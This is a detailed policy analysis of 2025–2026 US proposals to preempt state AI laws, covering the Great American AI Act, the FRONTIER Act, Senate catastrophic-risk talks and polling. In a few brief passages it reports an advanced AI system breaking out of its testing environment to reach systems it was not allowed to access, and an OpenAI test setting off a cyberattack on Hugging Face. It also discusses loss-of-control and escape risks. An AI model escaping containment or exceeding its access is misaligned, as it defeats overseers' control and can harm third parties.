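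Meanwhile, two other senators, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, were trying to pass related protections without preemption. They filed amendments to the annual defense bill, including the DEFIANCE Act, which targets sexually explicit deepfakes, and a measure that would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. Their effort weakened the White House's position, since members of Congress have little reason to give up state laws in exchange for protections they might get anyway.

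The Senate's leaders did not offer much hope either. John Thune, the majority leader, warned that many senators worried about overriding states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, wanted an AI law but saw little time to pass one. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer preferred to wait until after the November elections, when Democrats expected to be stronger. Blackburn had more reason to hurry because she was running for governor of Tennessee and hoping for Trump's endorsement.

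In July the House passed a bipartisan package of online child-safety bills (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*). But the House committee's version of KOSA lacked the duty of care that Blackburn considered essential, so any agreement with the Senate had to settle both that dispute and preemption. From September, the Senate's talks centered on catastrophic risk, which the June package had left out.

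## The Great American AI Act: preempting rules on development, sparing rules on use

In June 2026, while the White House bargained with Blackburn over children's safety, two House members proposed a different trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had defended the 2025 moratorium in committee, and Trahan had signed a letter against preemption in November 2025. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and the largest developers would have to follow federal safety rules instead.

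Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. Trahan wrote that she decided to back the bill because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities that Anthropic had announced in April. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that she had already faced significant pushback over preemption. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined the release.

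### Before release and after it

Section 121 of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid states and cities to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would stop states from passing such laws as well as enforcing them. Most of the act's 269 pages concern other matters, such as job training, cybersecurity and research.

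"Development" means what a developer does with a model before deployment. The definition names choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. "Deployment" means making the model available for use, copying or combination with other software. Section 121 then spares:

- laws of general applicability, along with all remedies under state common law;
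- laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including how companies distribute, offer or use AI products;
- the powers that the act itself gives to state officials.

This list does not mention child safety, likeness or elections, the subjects senators fought over in 2025. The draft sorts state laws by the stage of a model's life they regulate, whatever harm they address. A law on cloned voices or election advertisements survives if it governs how people use a finished model. The draft has no burden test like the one that sank the Blackburn–Cruz deal.

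The act also has no exemption for criminal law. Texas makes it a felony to train AI on a child's image to make abuse material. Almost no state law regulates training more specifically, so a defendant there could argue that section 121 blocks the prosecution. Few judges would welcome that argument, and federal law against such images would still apply, but one sentence in the exemptions could have ruled the argument out.

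### The three frontier-model laws

Press accounts disagreed about whether the draft would override state frontier-model laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the act "would not override those laws", referring to laws in California and Illinois. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would override some state laws, but did not list them in its opening summary.

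The sponsors' wording may have added to the confusion. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as state laws that the draft would "federalize", separately from those it would "preempt". The bill makes no such distinction. Section 121 is headed "Federalization of State laws", but its only operative sentence bans state laws about development. Federalizing SB 53 means preempting it and enacting a similar federal law.

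The three laws clearly fall within that ban. They are not laws of general applicability. Their central duty is to write and follow a plan for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the draft's definition of development ends with almost exactly that activity. Future of Privacy Forum also expected the clause to affect these three laws most.

Parts of the three laws might survive. A state could argue that a duty to report an incident involving a model already on the market concerns activity after deployment, a distinction similar to the one Kraus saw in the White House framework. Rules on a company's internal use of its own models might also survive. SB 53 and the draft's general definitions count a model as deployed only when a third party gets it, but section 121 has its own definition that doesn't mention a third party. California could claim that a company deploys a model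 by giving it to its own engineers, and that the state may therefore regulate what follows. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, and the core of all three laws would still be preempted.

### What the federal rules would require

Unlike the White House framework, the draft would replace the state laws it removes with federal duties. Large developers would have much the same duties as under the three state laws, and Bullock notes that the draft copies some of them almost word for word from SB 53. The table compares the draft's terms with those of the state laws, drawing on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

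| | Great American AI Act (draft) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for basic duties | More than $50 million a year | None | None | None |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours in the same emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
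| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audits | Every six months, by federally licensed auditors | Not required | Not required | Every year, with no licensing of auditors |
| Enforcement | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | The state | The state | The state |

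Under the $50 million revenue threshold, a new laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model without any federal obligations. State law would require it to publish a report on the model and disclose safety incidents.

The draft would give developers more time to report incidents than New York and Illinois do, but its reporting requirement is broader in one respect. Developers would have to report a theft of model weights, a failure of safeguards or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not cover a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

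It is hard to say whether the federal or state penalties are stronger. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal ones may be weaker, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But a developer that failed to publish a framework for a month could owe about $30 million under the draft, and it is less certain that a state could count each day separately.

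The audits are the biggest change. The draft's auditors, called independent verification organizations, would check compliance, as Illinois's do, and also judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Precautions would suffice if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping control.

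The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department, would license these auditors and could revoke their licenses. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center, compared with the roughly $15 million it receives now, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Bullock argues that licensing fixes a weakness in the Illinois law, under which companies choose and pay their auditors and have an incentive to pick lenient ones. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors under the draft, but a lenient auditor could lose its license.

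In return, the auditors get near-total immunity from lawsuits. If a model they reviewed later causes a catastrophe, victims could sue them only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This limit overrides state common law, which section 121 otherwise protects.

A more serious gap, according to Bullock, is that the draft fines companies for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records but sets no clear penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. A developer might pay for two critical reports a year and change nothing. The whistleblower section has a similar gap, because it protects employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report serious dangers that are legal. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix both.

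Bullock still rates the federal rules above the state ones because Commerce could write regulations under them. xAI meets the requirements of California's SB 53 with a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand more detail. Under the draft, Commerce could set a minimum quality for such frameworks.

### The role left to the states

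State attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential incident and audit reports, and could then sue developers for the same penalties the federal government could seek. Trahan's office compares this to the Clean Air Act and says that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

The enforcement provisions are weaker than that description suggests. A state must normally notify the US attorney general before it sues. If the US attorney general has already sued a developer, no state may sue it over the same violations. If the federal suit comes later, the state's case stops until the federal one ends, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A state could act if the federal government did nothing, but an administration that wanted to protect a company could end the state's case by filing its own and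 settling on lenient terms.

The opt-in also depends on regulations from the Commerce Department, which had missed its deadline to list "onerous" state laws under the December 2025 order. Bullock adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

### Three years, minus one

If Congress enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, state laws on development would lose their force that day. CAISI would have until the end of June to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. The federal duties and the preemption would both lapse in January 2030.

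The draft would preempt state law for three years, but a working federal substitute would be in place for only about two of them. During the first year, a developer would still have to publish a report with each new model, but it would be bound by a safety framework only if it chose to keep the one it had written for California. A clause delaying preemption until the federal duties began would have closed this gap.

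Trahan's office presents the sunset as a way to make Congress return to the subject. The credit-reporting preemption of 1996 also had an expiry date, and Congress made it permanent. This case differs in a way that helps the states, because a preempted law stays on the books unless the state repeals it. SB 53 and the others could be enforced again in 2030, so companies negotiating a renewal would know which state rules they would otherwise face. Congress would also have to renew the federal duties to keep them. But the draft gives preemption, transparency, audits and CAISI separate expiry clauses, so a later Congress could renew preemption and let the rest expire.

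### Three state laws on either side of the line

On a plain reading of the draft, a state law that forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm would survive preemption. The law is not general, because it singles out chatbots, but it regulates how a company offers an AI product, and the draft spares laws of that kind.

A company would reply that it can comply only by retraining the model, and that the law therefore in effect regulates development. Bullock thinks courts might accept this argument. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning, but courts have often considered what a state law does in practice when applying similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses,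 which only the federal government could do. Bullock thinks many state chatbot laws, including Idaho's, might be preempted.

The state would have a good answer if precautions other than retraining were enough. A company can screen a chatbot's replies with a separate filter, give the model standing instructions or keep minors out. The case would then depend on evidence about whether those methods work. The state could also cite the sentence sparing laws on "offering" AI products, which the meat statute lacked. The main requirements of California's SB 243, such as its reminders and crisis plans, would not be preempted on either reading.

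The result changes if the law specifies the method. A statute requiring companies to train their models not to discuss suicide with children would explicitly regulate training. Texas's broad AI statute (TRAIGA) forbids *developing* an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, and Bullock expects the draft to preempt that ban. A ban on offering such a system would be much more likely to survive. The same limit on state law applies when a company fine-tunes a model it bought from someone else, because the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the new version.

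**California's AB 2013** requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data. California could argue that posting a summary is part of releasing a product rather than developing a model, but Trahan's office lists the law as preempted, and Bullock agrees.

The sponsors object that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it burdens open-source programmers and startups as well as large laboratories. They would require transparency only from frontier developers. The federal report on a new frontier model would have to cover its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training data. A separate pilot program would produce a voluntary documentation template with a field for the training data cutoff date. Authors and musicians who rely on AB 2013 to learn whether a company used their work would have no federal equivalent, whatever the company's size.

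The draft's federal duties cover a handful of the most capable models, but its preemption covers the development of any AI model. For smaller models, section 121 removes state rules on development and puts nothing in their place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

Washington's law letting candidates sue over unlabeled deepfakes was at risk under the 2025 moratorium. It would stand under this draft because it puts the duty on whoever publishes a video made with a finished model. Most election-deepfake laws, civil or criminal, would stand for the same reason, and their sponsors would not need to ask for an exemption.

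Labeling rules are vulnerable to preemption when they apply to the company that makes the AI tool rather than to the advertiser. California's SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Trahan's office says the draft would preempt part of that law and leave federal standards officials to write voluntary guidelines. That would make it somewhat harder for election regulators to trace unlabeled deepfakes by their watermarks.

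### What critics said, and how the sponsors answered

In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the fullest case against the distinction between development and use. The group says that a business that puts someone else's model into an app has no access to the training data or weights, so only the developer can repair a biased or dangerous model. It adds that training records are often the only evidence of why something went wrong. The group argues that a state allowed to regulate use but not development could therefore act only where little can be done. It concludes that the Act would weaken laws on child safety, civil rights, employment, likeness and frontier risk.

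The argument is strongest on civil rights. General discrimination laws would survive, and a rejected job applicant could still sue an employer. But most AI systems that discriminate do so without anyone intending it, and developers hold the records needed to prove it. Under the draft, a state could require an employer to test a hiring tool it had bought, but could not require the developer to test the model for bias before selling it. Bullock goes further and expects the draft to preempt Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's AI Act, along with some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Trahan's office lists consumer privacy among the subjects the draft would preserve.

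The group overstates its case on likeness when it argues that the only way to stop a model from copying a singer is to train it differently. Tennessee's ELVIS Act governs the publishing of cloned voices and the distribution of cloning tools, and the draft spares laws on both. The act does not require developers to change how they train models. It would be safer under this draft than under the deal Blackburn negotiated to protect it.

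Child safety rules fall somewhere between rules on development and rules on use, as the chatbot example shows. Retraining may be the best remedy, but a state can ask for others.

The group also complains that the draft "contains no substantive requirements for model safety". This is only partly fair. The draft sets no clear penalty for a bad audit, but its audits would judge whether precautions are adequate, which none of the three state laws requires.

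The sponsors respond that states would keep a great deal of authority. Trahan's office points to every law on deployment and use, to product liability and other common-law claims, and to general laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and child sexual abuse material. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it preserves "the ability of states and parents to protect children" in a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Because the draft preserves common-law remedies, a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot could sue the developer over a defective design even if the defect arose in training. But states would lose the power to require precautions during development, before anyone is hurt. Neither Houchin's statement nor the FAQ addresses child-safety rules that apply to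 training.

Bullock, who studies catastrophic risk, disagrees with both camps. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but would vote against it as written. He points to 12 June, when the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Officials had improvised a licensing system with no process for the company, and he thinks a statute would work better. He also thinks the federal government needs to start building expertise now, since states could not manage a serious AI emergency.

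He objects to the breadth of the preemption, mainly because it would block laws that states have not yet written. SB 53 and its successors were meant as a start. As models become more dangerous, states might pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the draft would forbid them. States have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal framework that is adequate in 2026 could stay in place long after it becomes inadequate.

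Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would override only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. He wrote that if the sponsors believed their text already did only this, an amendment making it clear would win over or neutralize most AI safety groups and many child-safety advocates.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Few people defended the draft as it stood. The House Democrats' commission on AI said it did not meet "the enormity of the moment". The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the bill unlikely to get out of committee because some in industry and Congress opposed it.

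On 23 July the same six sponsors narrowed the proposal, introducing its part on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* gives its number as H.R. 9925. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes a uniform national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". Bullock would have accepted preemption on nearly the same subjects, which do not include training data or companion chatbots.

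The new bill also changed who counts as a frontier developer. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the term covers any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The summary omits the June draft's requirement of $50 million in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that the bill ties coverage to how much a company spends on AI research and development. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but has not sold anything.

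Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the text. Houchin urged its passage, saying that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was not supposed to access.

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce in September, when senators were negotiating their own frontier-model draft.

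## The Senate talks on catastrophic risk, September to December 2026

While the FRONTIER Act sat in a House committee, three senators tried to write their own frontier-model law. They were Majority Leader John Thune; Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text when the terms leaked in mid-September, and the talks stalled two weeks later. Reporters got these details from Senate aides and lobbyists, and the senators could have changed any of those terms.

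### How the talks began

Thune and Klobuchar's new bill built on an AI innovation and accountability bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Over the summer, though, child safety came first. On 20 July President Trump met Senate Republicans about an AI package built around the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation.

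The subject changed in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Sources told Semafor that this was the main motive for the senators' bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Members of Congress were already alarmed because an OpenAI test had set off a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Coxon's resignation probably hurried the senators more than it gave them the idea, since Thune and Klobuchar had a bill to build on.

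OpenAI was pushing in the same direction. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. He also said it would support state laws that strengthen AI safety, so OpenAI was not simply asking Congress to preempt state laws.

### The reported terms

Reuters published the main terms on 11 September, and Stan (2026) summarized them in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would cover only the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. Developers of these models would have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that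 a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of care would go further than the state laws. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company can comply with a thin one. Under a duty of care, the government could argue that the precautions themselves were inadequate. Two senior Republican senators were discussing such a duty for AI laboratories even though House Republicans had just removed one for social media platforms from their version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

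The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. No state frontier-model law in force gives officials the power to block a release.

The closest published text is in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government restrict a frontier model in an emergency. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a model by any other route on the ground that a catastrophe was imminent. That would rule out improvised measures like the export controls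 the administration used in June to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, at least where imminent catastrophe was the reason.

Cruz wrote on X that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. The definition in the House's June draft is broader and also covers cyberattacks and models that escape control. If the Senate bill had followed Cruz's description, it would have left out the danger that Coxon had resigned over. States with rules on loss of control would then have had a strong interest in the exact wording of the preemption clause, because one that covered all state rules on frontier safety could have removed theirs without a federal rule to replace them.

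### Which state laws the override would have reached

Stan reports that the draft would override state AI laws. Without a text, we can only infer the override's scope, and two versions are plausible.

A broad override would have resembled the 2025 moratorium, and Cruz would have needed a list of exemptions for it. He had already conceded the main ones, for children's online safety and artists' likenesses, in his deal with Blackburn, which Reuters described in *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025).

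A narrow override would have displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk. This seems more likely, because the bill covered only that subject and a handful of companies. The Senate's 53 Republicans also needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, and the House sponsors had already had to narrow their preemption clause between June and July.

The FRONTIER Act shows what a narrow override might look like in practice. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, namely how they disclose risks, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what its savings clauses keep:

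- generally applicable law;
- rules for companies and individuals that deploy or use AI;
- protections for minors;
- rules on state governments' own purchasing.

That summary of the list leaves out likeness, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act would hardly need to be on it because the act has nothing to do with audits or incident reports. The same is true of election-deepfake laws. A California rule requiring chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine would be safe both because it protects minors and because it, too, covers a different subject.

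The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been exposed under either version. LaCasse reports that California's Governor Newsom had just signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by the start of 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling covered audits.

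The House wording would raise questions about all five. "New" obligations could mean those a state adopts after the federal act, in which case SB 53 and the other existing laws would survive, or any obligations beyond the federal ones, whatever their date. AB 1405 could also be defended because it regulates auditors, while section 9(b) protects developers. A company could reply that a rule about who may audit it is an obligation on the company too. Both questions would be hard for a court to settle, and a Senate bill that borrowed the wording would have raised the same questions.

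### What had changed since 2025

Both 2025 attempts lacked a meaningful federal standard, as Transformer observed, and the bargaining was over exemptions for children and artists, not frontier models.

By September 2026, the federal bill focused on frontier safety. State frontier-model laws were still the most likely to be preempted, but Congress would now replace them with federal duties, possibly stronger ones. State child-safety and likeness laws no longer needed a senator to secure an exemption, provided that preemption stayed within the bill's subject. By contrast, the White House's June offer to Blackburn would have replaced state rules on children and likeness with federal ones.

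Bullock traces the change in Washington to the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Until then, administration officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks and had tried to preempt state safety laws. Once they and the senators took those risks seriously, a bill that only removed state safeguards was much harder to defend.

### Where the talks broke down

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go.

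The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to run a testing program. Lori Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to be responsible, "out in the open where the public can see it". Thom Tillis, the retiring Republican who had cast the only vote for the moratorium, thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself.

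Who tests a model matters if the government can block its release. Officials can only block a model they know to be dangerous, and if developers do the testing, the evidence for a block would come from the company that the block would hurt.

The senators had also not settled how strong the government's power should be, and they faced resistance from outside the talks. On 14 September Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that AI companies "can self-police". Both men had backed preemption for a year, but the bill that would deliver some of it would also let federal officials stop a product launch.

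Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. Roll Call reported that she opposed a light-touch approach, and also opposed preempting state law if the federal standard was too weak. In a floor speech on 15 September she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Klobuchar could negotiate without her, but finding six more Democratic votes over her objections would have been difficult.

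The three senators were at one point close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

There was very little time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said on 15 September that he did not see a solution that would get a vote. John Kennedy of Louisiana told Semafor that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the *lame duck*, the session between the election and January. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy planned instead to ask the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a requirement for a "kill switch" that companies themselves would control.

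By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### A voluntary accord and two Democratic plans

No bill was expected soon, and each side acted on its own. Cruz blocked a Democratic bill to create an AI safety board. Trump, who opposed new legislation, reached a voluntary accord with AI companies in September.

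The White House had already been working on a voluntary security framework. It gave a few technology companies an outline in August but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, arguing that the public should know how the government reviews frontier models before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the document.

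A voluntary accord between companies and the president cannot override state law, whatever its terms, because preemption requires a statute or a regulation that an agency issues under one. A developer that signed still had to publish its framework in California and could not cite the accord as a defense. Companies could still use the accord to argue to legislators that state rules were unnecessary.

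Two Democrats released AI proposals on the same Wednesday in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell's was a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. The other, from a House member, was a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages.

Cantwell had been fairly consistent in opposing broad preemption of state law without ruling out preemption altogether. She had been the lead Democratic negotiator in both preemption fights of 2025. When Trump signed the executive order that December, she condemned its "overly broad preemption" but in the same statement called for a bipartisan national framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025). The following spring she said she wanted a federal standard that assured people AI was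 safe, reliable and "respectful of people's work" (quoted in Rep. Lieu's office, *Cantwell signals openness to AI framework*). So she might trade away some state authority, though only for a federal law much stronger than anything Cruz had offered in 2025.

Injured people usually sue under state tort law, which the June 2026 House draft promised to preserve. Making those suits easier would conflict with the March framework, in which the White House warned Congress about "open-ended liability". If House Democrats demand liability provisions in return for supporting preemption, the companies will have to accept more than reporting duties to get it.

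### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee Cruz now runs. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work on AI. He was also reportedly open to a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California were promoting.

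Trahan has already changed her offer. On 19 November her office published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. This would preempt state laws weaker than the federal act but keep more protective ones. The bill she introduced in July, with Obernolte as its Republican sponsor, would have stopped states from adding obligations in its three areas.

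Deciding which law is "more protective" could be hard. Suppose the final act kept the terms of the June draft. Illinois requires an audit once a year, and the federal act would require one every six months from a licensed auditor, so the Illinois audit rule would probably be preempted. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while the federal act would usually give them 15 days, so New York's deadline should stand. But New York requires no audits, so a court that compared the two laws as a whole might find New York's less protective and preempt the deadline along with the rest. Congress faced the same problem with car exhaust, and in 1977 it let California judge its standards "in the aggregate". The new summary's phrase leaves unclear whether laws would be compared rule by rule or as a whole, and a bill would need to specify.

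The administration can still pursue preemption without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and a court would have to decide whether it does. The child-safety exemption in the December 2025 order would not limit the commission.

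In early December, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. A lame-duck committee vote was the only route Cruz had left open for the year, and Democrats had little reason to help him because they would be writing the bill themselves a few weeks later.

They will struggle to find anyone on the other side who wants what they are offering. A state with no frontier-model law loses nothing under a floor, and the states with the strictest laws keep them. A developer would take on federal duties and still have to follow New York's deadline. That is much less than the single national rule the companies have sought since 2025. The bill would also need President Trump's signature.

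## Why likeness, child-safety, election and frontier-model laws fared differently

Seven federal texts published between May 2025 and July 2026 either proposed preempting state AI laws or listed ones that preemption should spare. The table compares how they would have treated six kinds of state law. "Named" means that the text lists the subject as exempt. "If general" means that it spares laws on the subject only if they are generally applicable, and "if criminal" means only if they carry criminal penalties. "Replaced" means that a federal rule would take the state law's place, and "displaced" means that the state law would be preempted with no federal rule to replace it. "Untouched" means that the text does not try to preempt that kind of law.

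| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Executive order, section 8(b), December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | If general or criminal | Named | Not mentioned | Replaced | Replaced, but older state laws named | Untouched | Untouched |
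| Child sexual abuse material | If criminal | Named | Named | Named | Named | Untouched, except rules on training | Named |
| Child online safety and chatbots | If general | Named | Named | If general, otherwise replaced | Federal floor | Untouched, except rules on training | Named |
| Election deepfakes | If criminal | If general | Not mentioned | If general | Named | Untouched | Untouched |
| Algorithmic discrimination | If general | If general | Singled out as a target | If general | Untouched | Displaced for developers | Untouched |
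| Frontier models | Displaced | Displaced | Not mentioned | Displaced | Untouched | Replaced | Replaced |

Some state protections were less safe than they look in the table. The Blackburn–Cruz deal attached its burden test to every exemption. Any subject left out of Section 8(b) was exposed, because that section was the only limit on what the president's advisers could recommend preempting. Blackburn's own draft looks generous largely because it has no general clause preempting state AI laws.

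The table leaves out three offers that had no published text. According to press reports, negotiators on the defense bill discussed sparing child-safety laws. The package the White House offered Blackburn in June 2026 would have replaced state rules on likeness and children's online safety and left state laws on the other subjects in place. The proposal discussed in the Senate that September would have replaced state frontier-model laws.

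Laws on child sexual abuse material fared best, while no text names frontier-model laws as exempt. Likeness laws went from an exemption to a federal replacement in nine months.

### Public support

Recent polls show that frontier-model rules are about as popular with voters as rules on voices or children, so popularity does not explain which laws Congress exempted.

Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports an Ipsos poll on AI copies of people. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, covers campaign deepfakes and automated decisions. The figure on children comes from an Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media, cited in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). On frontier models, the June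 2026 figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and the November 2025 figure comes from *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress.

| Subject | What the pollsters proposed | Respondents | In favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Protect people from "unauthorized use of their voice and visual likeness" in AI replicas | Americans, August 2025 | 84% | 84% |
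| Election deepfakes | "Prohibit political campaigns, including PACs, from using deepfakes" in their advertisements | 2,509 adults, February 2026 | 82% | 85% |
| Child online safety | Congress should not ban state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online | Likely voters, May 2025 | 81% | Not given |
| Algorithmic decisions | New AI programs that make critical decisions must first pass a government-designed test | 2,509 adults, February 2026 | 78% | 78% |
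| Frontier models | Mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models, rather than no regulation | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 78% | 77% |
| Frontier models | "Minimum national safety standards before releasing new models", rather than letting developers decide | 2,257 likely voters, November 2025 | 86% | 82% |

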